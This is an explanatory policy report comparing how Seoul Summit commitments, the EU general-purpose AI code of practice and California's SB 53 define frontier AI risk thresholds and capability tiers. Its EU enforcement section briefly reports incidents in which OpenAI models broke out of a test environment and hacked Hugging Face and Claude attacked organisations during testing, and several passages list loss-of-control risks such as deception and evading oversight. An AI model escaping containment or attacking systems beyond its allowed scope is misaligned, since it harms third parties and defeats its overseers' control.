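# Harmonizing capability thresholds and risk taxonomies across US, Chinese, EU and UK frontier AI frameworks

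## Terms and the Seoul commitments

Frontier AI frameworks set out when a highly capable model becomes too dangerous to develop or release without further safeguards. The European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom all have them, some as law and others as guidance, and the large developers have written their own. Most cover the same few dangers, namely that a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, help someone attack critical computer systems, or act outside its developer's control. But they set their thresholds at different levels and often measure different things. A company that offers one model in several of these markets has to satisfy several definitions of the same hazard. A regulator who receives a test report from abroad has to work out whether the test measured what her own rules require.

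In an early attempt at a common starting point, companies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 promised to set thresholds, and ministers promised to look for shared ones. Both promises use terms that a newcomer will need to learn first.

### Models, tests and frameworks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so which models qualify changes over time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that an earlier official definition compared models with "today's most advanced models" and that the Seoul version dropped "today's". The paper's examples were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, none of which would qualify now. Each law defines the boundary differently, often with a numerical threshold.

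That number is usually training compute, the count of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. It is a poor guide to danger, but it is convenient for lawmakers because a developer can measure it easily and forecast it early.

Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. For example, a model that recites a laboratory protocol gives little uplift to a biology student who could already find it with a search engine, but it gives her more if it can also work out why her third attempt failed. Measured uplift depends on the tester's baseline, which could be search engines alone or could include models that other companies have already released.

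Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability in a test through prompting, tools, more computation or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). A model that ordinarily refuses questions about toxins may answer them once an attacker has fine-tuned the refusals away, so a test of the ordinary version can underestimate what the model can do. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the model's ability. The framework is excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of company policies by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

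A safety framework is the published document in which a developer names the risks it tests for, the thresholds it sets, and what it will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first of them in late 2023. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, described their usual structure as "if-then" in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. The developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without extra safeguards. If so, the developer adds safeguards and asks whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it.

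### One model and three kinds of line

Suppose a company has just trained a general-purpose model using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model is unusually good at biology. Three kinds of threshold may now matter to the company.

A legal trigger is the fact that brings a model or its developer under a rule. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The invented model is above that cutoff but would have been below the 10²⁶ cutoff in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. Neither cutoff depends on what a model knows about biology, so a model that took the same number of operations to train but knew nothing about pathogens would be classified the same way. Koessler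 and colleagues call such a number a compute threshold and would use it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Legal triggers can also be facts about the company, such as its revenue.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, a developer might set the threshold at the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science education make a known biological weapon. Testers can try to measure this ability with expert questions, laboratory tasks, or trials that compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. A model that has the ability has crossed the threshold, whether or not anyone has ever wanted to misuse it.

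A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company whose decision to release a system raises the risk of a biological weapon reaching malicious hands by 0.01%. A risk threshold would settle in advance whether that increase is too large. The risk depends on the model's ability, but also on how many people want such a weapon, whether they can get access to the model, how well the safeguards hold and how prepared the public health system is. So the invented model could cross the capability threshold but stay under the risk threshold if the company gave access only to a few vetted laboratories. A slightly weaker model, released for anyone to download and modify, might stay under the capability threshold but cross the risk threshold.

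Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds for AI, too, because they refer directly to harm. Risk thresholds can also measure different dangers in the same units, such as deaths or dollars of damage, which can keep a company from unknowingly being strict about biology and lax about cyberattacks. Capability thresholds lack this check. Koessler and colleagues found that companies writing them mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was.

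Nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and a company that must stay under a numerical limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. The paper therefore recommends an indirect method, which is to decide how much risk is acceptable, trace how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, find the capability at which the risk would become too great, and use that capability as the working threshold. Most company frameworks set capability thresholds without deciding how much risk is acceptable. So a compute figure in one text and a capability level in another are not looser and stricter versions of the same limit.

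### Harmonization, equivalence and mutual recognition

Governments can fit their rules together in more than one way, and it helps to stay with the biology example.

Harmonization means agreeing on a common minimum threshold and a shared way to measure it, while leaving anyone free to be stricter. For example, Britain and the EU might agree that any model able to guide a science undergraduate through making a known pathogen needs safeguards, and agree on a test for that ability. Civil nuclear power is only partly harmonized in this sense. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) describes international standards that leave the numbers to national regulators, so the American limit for the risk of reactor failure is one in 10,000 per reactor-year and the French limit is ten times stricter.

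Equivalence is a finding by one authority that another's rules achieve the same result as its own, even though the wording differs. For example, an EU authority might conclude that a developer who has complied with a Californian law has in substance met the European requirement. California would not have to do anything in return.

Mutual recognition is an agreement in which each side accepts specified test results or assessments from the other. If a British institute had run the biology test on the invented model, the EU would accept the result, and the UK would accept a European one. Each side could still decide for itself what the developer must do next.

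At Seoul, governments began with definitions, but it is an open question whether definitions have to be settled before governments recognize each other's tests. A test result may be of little use to a regulator who defines the danger differently, which is a reason to settle definitions first. However, institutes that test the same model side by side may discover which definitions they need, and could write them down afterwards.

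### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The commitments are voluntary, and AGORA archives the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its eight clauses cover assessing and managing risk, accountability inside the company, and openness to outsiders. Each signatory commits to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

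Under Clause II, companies undertake to set out the thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable". They must explain how they chose them, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and check whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is to doing so. Under Clause IV, a company may continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. "In the extreme", where no mitigation can keep the risk below those thresholds, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

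Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own risk thresholds. It should do so with input from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", the government of the country where it has its headquarters. OpenAI would consult the US government, Mistral the French government and Zhipu the Chinese government, but the text does not require the three governments to consult one another. By contrast, Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to prove that their products meet the standard. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds, although they encourage companies to start experimenting with them.

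The commitments also leave the form of a threshold open. A company may define one by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment context or "other relevant risk factors", so long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. The commitments do not list the severe risks. For the hypothetical biology model, three signatories could all comply with clause II if one based its threshold on what a novice can do with the model, another on a maximum probability of an attack, and a third on how long the safeguards withstand a skilled attacker.

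One requirement does favour a common standard. Thresholds should align with the international agreements to which a developer's home government is a party, and the United States, China, Britain and the EU's members are all bound by the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. But those conventions ban the weapons without defining how much help from software is too much.

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen initial signatories: nine from the United States (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two from South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics), two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), and one each from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports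 that the organizers approached Chinese companies before the summit, and that the absence of other Chinese signatories was not necessarily due to a lack of interest. MLex (2025) reports that four more companies signed on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit: Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. This brought the total to twenty, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models are among China's best known, have not signed.

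### What the ministers promised

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to a separate text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The countries included the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates.

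The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China among the signatories but records that Chinese representatives attended in person and joined the discussion. MLex (2024) also reported that day that China attended the ministerial meetings but was not part of the agreements. China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, a more general document from the same summit, either, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. A Chinese company had therefore promised to set thresholds with input from a government that had made no promise about them.

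The ministers went further than the companies in one respect, by naming specific dangers. They recognized that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They also recognized that such risks could come from a model able or inclined to evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without human permission. They set no capability level for either danger and did not define "meaningfully". Cyberattacks, which most company frameworks cover, are not among the named examples.

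Ministers promised only to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France. The British press release called this an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds", but the clause in the statement does not contain the word "shared". The two Seoul texts also describe slightly different thresholds. Ministers were looking for the point at which a risk becomes severe without mitigation, while companies were to find the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. A government could well set the first threshold much lower than the second.

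In the statement's clause on testing, governments also planned to work through their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that evaluate models, to share evaluation datasets where appropriate, collaborate on testing guidelines and aim for "interoperability". This clause does not depend on the thresholds, so the institutes could start joint tests before anyone agreed where to set them.

The declaration from the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 concerned inclusive and sustainable AI. It noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but set no limits of its own. The summit did not produce the thresholds that the governments at Seoul had set out to define, and the declaration no longer mentioned that task. The signatories had also changed since Seoul, as China signed the Paris declaration and the United States and the United Kingdom declined.

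Companies have kept signing pledges since then. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined a White House commitment. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as focused on independent audits and "robust internal controls". In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms, though the French group CeSIA objected that the text lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). In early December, several of the same companies accepted ten principles for "responsible development", negotiated after a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Audits can help show whether a company has kept to its own threshold,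 but they don't make different companies' thresholds more alike.

### What the signatories have published

The companies' deadline was also the Paris summit. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that month that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met their commitments.

Several more signatories published frameworks later. By December 2025, METR's survey included published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. According to METR's undated list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight had published none (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu), IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

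All three Chinese signatories are among the eight without a published framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight, including every Chinese signatory. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, still found no published framework from Zhipu or Mistral. Signatories outside China, such as Mistral, have therefore also failed to publish, but the Seoul process has yielded no Chinese company threshold to compare with a Western one.

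METR's December 2025 edition, the latest of its counts, records which elements appear in the twelve published policies.

| Element of the policy | Policies that include it (of 12) | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
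| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 | none |

(Model weights are the numerical values that make up a trained model; whoever steals them has the model.)

When METR first made this comparison, in August 2024, it covered three policies, all of which used capability thresholds. It now covers twelve, and three of the newer ones don't use them. Those three companies may still meet the letter of clause II of the Seoul commitments, which lets them define thresholds in another way. All twelve policies promise safeguards, accountability and updates. They agree least on elicitation, as five don't commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing. This is what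 a regulator would most need to know about before relying on someone else's test.

Signatories meet Clause IV less well. It covers both development and deployment, and only six of the twenty signatories have policies with conditions for halting both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. That count is probably too high now. METR counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4 first. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, judged in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do. It does allow a company's approach to "evolve" if the company publishes its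 reasons, and a company could defend a looser pledge on that ground.

Even where a threshold exists, an outsider may be unable to apply it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the same twelve companies' documents, found the commitments too vague to predict what a company would decide or to check afterwards whether it had honored them. A company that adopted the best current practice on every point would score 54% in the assessment, three times the median.

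The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in its report that developers share neither a quantitative definition of how severe a harm must be to count nor a baseline for measuring uplift. In mid-2025, Anthropic's initial assessments compared a model with what was available in 2023, while Meta asked whether a model made possible something that no existing tool could do, including other companies' frontier models. Suppose that the biology model from earlier is about as capable as one that a rival has already released. It may give a novice a great deal of help compared with what was available in 2023, but almost none compared with what is on the market now. A company using the 2023 baseline would then have to add safeguards and a company using Meta's would not, yet both could say that they had set a threshold, explained it and kept to it, as they agreed to do at Seoul.

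## How the EU code of practice defines unacceptable risk

At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds but faced no penalty if they didn't. In the European Union, the AI Act requires the companies behind the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a code of practice published on 10 July 2025 gives them one way to do so. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with thresholds (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

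The chapter leaves each provider to set its own level of unacceptable risk rather than setting one level for all. A provider, in the Act's terms, is a company that develops a model and offers it in Europe. Each provider writes down its level, justifies it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules), and commits to staying within it.

### Which models the chapter covers

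The chapter applies to models above the AI Act's cutoff of 10²⁵ operations, including the biology model from the previous section. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that the Commission may designate a model below that cutoff if its impact or capabilities are equivalent. General-purpose models between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations otherwise have only the lighter duties on transparency and copyright. Exceeding 10²⁵ only creates a presumption of systemic risk, so the biology model's provider could still argue under Article 52 that the model, exceptionally, poses none.

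The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard rises as models improve, while the compute threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale.

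A provider must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release. Confirmation means that the company's own managers have given the necessary approvals. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days but does not have to approve it.

### Four named risks and a search for others

Every provider must assess four "specified" risks.

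| Specified risk | What it covers | How a model might contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents | Significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the harm they could do, at any stage from design to use |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking, or building other AI systems on its own |
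| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Significantly lowering barriers or increasing impact, for example by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Significantly better persuasion, deception or personal targeting, especially over long conversations in which people don't notice the influence |

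These definitions are more detailed than the ministers' wording at Seoul, but they don't quantify "significantly", just as the Seoul wording didn't quantify "meaningfully".

The provider must then look for further risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include major accidents, the concentration of power, and threats to privacy and non-human welfare. The provider keeps the risks that fit the Act's definition of systemic risk.

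Suppose testers find that the biology model gives bad advice to people in a mental-health crisis. The provider adds this risk to its list because public mental health is one of the code's examples. But if much weaker models give equally bad advice just as often, the provider could reasonably conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It could then leave the risk out of the systemic risk process, however serious the risk is, though other laws might still apply.

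For each risk that remains, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, or a word such as "moderate".

### Tiers, margins and the decision to proceed

The provider then needs a way to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it divides each risk into tiers, which are steps on a scale of what a model can do. The measure sets three conditions:

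- The provider must define the tiers by the model's capabilities. It may add the model's propensities (how it tends to behave), risk estimates or other suitable metrics.
- The tiers must be measurable.
- At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached.

Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks. For any other risk, a provider may use different criteria if tiers don't suit it.

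A provider might write three tiers for biology. A model reaches the first when it can explain a known pathogen as well as a textbook, the second when novices using it can complete half of a set of laboratory tasks, and the third when it can help trained scientists design something new. The framework must describe, at a high level, the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. If a model reaches the third tier, the provider must add a fourth, because otherwise the framework would not specify what further ability would require stronger safeguards.

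A model can reach a tier and still be acceptable. For example, a provider might decide that a second-tier model is safe enough with safeguards that block dangerous questions and monitor for misuse. The provider has to explain how the tiers and safeguards together keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. This resembles the indirect method Koessler and colleagues recommend, in which a capability level stands in for a limit on risk. However, a provider can follow the code without quantifying the risk it is willing to accept.

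The provider must also leave a safety margin. The code requires this margin to account for the uncertainty that testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, that the model may improve after the test, and that users may find a way round the safeguards. It specifies only that the margin be "appropriate", without giving a size. If novices using the biology model complete 44% of the laboratory tasks, six points short of the second tier, a provider with a ten-point margin would treat the model as having reached that tier, while one with a five-point margin would not.

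Under Measure 4.2, a provider may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going any further. Where necessary, it must also withhold, restrict or recall the model.

The provider sends the AI Office a report explaining its decision by the time it releases the model. The report must include the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The full report can arrive up to fifteen business days late if the AI Office has an interim version and believes the provider is acting in good faith. The AI Office can object, but the provider need not wait for its consent, so the code does not create a licensing system.

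### Whether self-chosen tiers mean anything

Two providers can follow every step and still disagree about the same model. One might require strong safeguards once a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, while the other might require them only once a model can help an expert make a more dangerous one. Both scales are measurable and based on capabilities, and both could include a tier that the model has not reached. The second provider would have to justify allowing novices that much help, because the code's definition mentions lowering barriers. Both providers would comply if the AI Office accepted that justification.

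Critics see this as a serious weakness. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office enforces against definitions it has little control over and cannot easily compare. Providers decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible but leave providers free to make them.

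*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report by the research organisation GovAI, reaches a similar conclusion about biology. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so their results are hard to compare. GovAI recommends that providers map each capability threshold to a named response and report uplift in a standard format. Some of its recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code.

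CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but considers it critical that they choose in advance, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance to suit a particular release. This is a good reply to the objection that the tiers are empty. A company with a finished model and a competitor about to launch has a strong incentive to decide that its threshold was too cautious, but that is harder to justify if the regulator already has the threshold in writing.

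The code lets providers update their frameworks, and it does not rule out an update between a worrying test result and a release. A provider could therefore move the threshold for unacceptable risk at that point, but it would have to record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

Providers have to publish summaries of their frameworks only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. A regulator in London or Washington might therefore be unable to see a threshold that the AI Office has on file.

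Choosing tiers early also doesn't correct a tier that was too lax from the start. For that, the AI Office has to rely on the requirement that tiers be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. It can also compare a provider with its competitors, because the code defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best methods. That could lead a provider far behind the others to raise its standards, but it would be less useful if the whole industry were too lax. The tiers therefore constrain each company but do little to align thresholds across companies.

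### Evidence from outside the company

The code requires a provider to run its own tests and to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks. The provider can skip the independent evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if it has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

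The code says evaluators should have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and suggests at least twenty business days for most risks and methods, for both in-house and outside teams. Evaluators should also have adequate access, which may include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Elicitation must be at least state of the art and must match what the relevant misusers could achieve. Cohere and xAI have signed up to this chapter, although METR found no commitment to full elicitation in either company's published policy.

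An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. The definition does not mention nationality, so a British government institute could test the biology model and the provider could include the results in its report to the AI Office. The report would have to explain how the testers elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which would give a regulator much of what it needs to judge someone else's test.

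Foreign evidence can also enter when providers look for further risks, since they must take into account relevant information from initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for the purpose. The code gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example. Neither route requires a treaty or a shared threshold, but both fall well short of mutual recognition because the AI Office does not have to accept a foreign institute's conclusions.

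The AI Office is working out which evaluators' tests to trust. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a second workshop, in January 2027, on evaluators who work inside a company with employee-like access. Its topics include whether a regulator should grade these evaluators. A published grading system could also help authorities elsewhere decide whether to trust the same evaluators.

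The "similarly safe or safer" rule lets a provider rely on the assessment of an earlier model. Suppose the provider of the biology model has already taken it through the full process, found its risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office. The model can now serve as a "safe reference model". If the provider then builds a smaller and cheaper version, it can treat that version as similarly safe for biological risk on three conditions:

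- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The smaller model then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

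A provider can rarely use a competitor's model as the reference, because the provider would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the model's weights. Models that were on the market before the code was published can qualify as references without having gone through the process, unless there are other grounds for concern. This exemption matters less with each new generation, since a model that scores higher than its reference on the relevant benchmarks usually needs its own assessment. The rule shows that a regulator can accept one model's assessment in place of another's when the two models are similar enough. Except for those older models, however, the AI Office must have the reference model's report, so an assessment sent only to an American regulator would not count.

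### Signatories and enforcement

By early September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code and xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. These 22 companies include nine of the twenty Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The Commission's list did not include Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or the three Chinese companies that signed at Seoul. Many of the code's signatories are small, and the safety chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk.

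A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act and show by "alternative adequate means" that it has assessed and reduced the risks. GovAI notes that the code informs how the Commission judges those alternatives. The code could therefore influence the thresholds of companies that never agreed to it. The code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A harmonised European standard would carry more weight than the code. Under Article 55, providers may rely on the code until such a standard appears, and a provider that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. A standard that defined biological tiers, for example, would give providers a strong reason to adopt the same tiers.

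The European Commission's guidance from late October, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), interprets the code's rules on who inside a company oversees, manages, monitors and checks systemic risk. It may clarify who is answerable for a risk tier, but it won't determine where the tier should be set.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027 (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*), but not enforcement for general-purpose models. The Commission can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation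 unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so the AI Office will probably depend heavily on what providers and outside evaluators send it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

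In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents from the summer. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

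Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that they could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code covers this stage, as signatories commit to assessing risks throughout development and to stopping development of a model whose risks are unacceptable. But the code is a way of complying with the Act and cannot extend it. If the exemption covers tests like these, the AI Office may be unable to fine a company that ignores its own risk tiers before release.

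## How the United States and the United Kingdom define dangerous capability

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a national law like the EU's AI Act. Three American states have passed binding rules for frontier developers, while the federal government offers advice and voluntary testing. A UK government institute tests models and publishes its methods, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

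### Who and what California's SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after vetoing a tougher bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI texts by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that SB 53 leaves out the vetoed bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, as well as its duties on companies that supply computing power. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish how they handle extreme risks and to follow what they publish.

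*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's cutoff. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The biology model from the earlier sections, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, therefore falls under the European rules but not the Californian ones. If its developer used another 8 × 10²⁵ operations for further training, the Californian rules would cover it too.

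Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $40 million in revenue could use investors' money to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It would have to report serious incidents, avoid misleading anyone about catastrophic risk, and publish a short report covering matters such as the model's languages and intended uses. It would not have to set a threshold for biology or any other area, even though its model could be as dangerous as a large company's. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that additional legislation may be needed for smaller developers.

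The compute and revenue figures may change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, but it is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

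SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does to cause it. The risk must be "foreseeable and material". The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
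- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

California's list leaves out some cases a newcomer might expect. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the attack probably doesn't qualify, even if many patients die, because humans are overseeing the model's conduct. The EU code would cover the same attack because it includes models that make large attacks easier for people to carry out. California's list also omits large-scale manipulation, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

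The definition partly settles the dispute about baselines for uplift. It excludes the risk from information that is already publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from "a source other than a foundation model", so a company can discount information found in a textbook but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. This is closer to Anthropic's comparison with what was available in 2023 than to Meta's comparison with everything on the market. But the exclusion covers only information, so a company could still argue that its model doesn't "materially contribute" to a danger that a rival's model has already created.

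SB 53 attaches no probability to its figures of 50 people and $1 billion, so they don't amount to a risk threshold. A "foreseeable and material" risk might mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. The law also doesn't forbid a company to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The figures determine which dangers a company's safety framework has to address, and the company decides how much of each danger it will accept.

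### Fines for breaking one's own framework

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. One is how it defines and tests thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Others include safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. California does not approve the thresholds or suggest a level for them. However, the commitments in a framework are legally binding, as *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains to staff at AI companies. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

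A $1 million fine under SB 53 is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a company that only just counts as large. The EU could fine the same company at least €15 million for a serious breach of its duties. Still, SB 53 lets courts enforce what was a voluntary promise at Seoul.

If a company's framework rules out releasing any model that helps novices complete at least half of a set of laboratory tasks, and the company releases one that helps them complete 55%, the attorney general would have a fairly simple case. The same release would be much harder to challenge if the framework promised only to "consider" laboratory results. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to advise vague wording. The main check is the duty to publish a compliant framework, which a document that doesn't really describe any thresholds may not meet.

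A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This appears to let a company loosen a threshold and release a model before it publishes the change or justifies it. The EU code gives a company five business days to send its updated framework to the AI Office.

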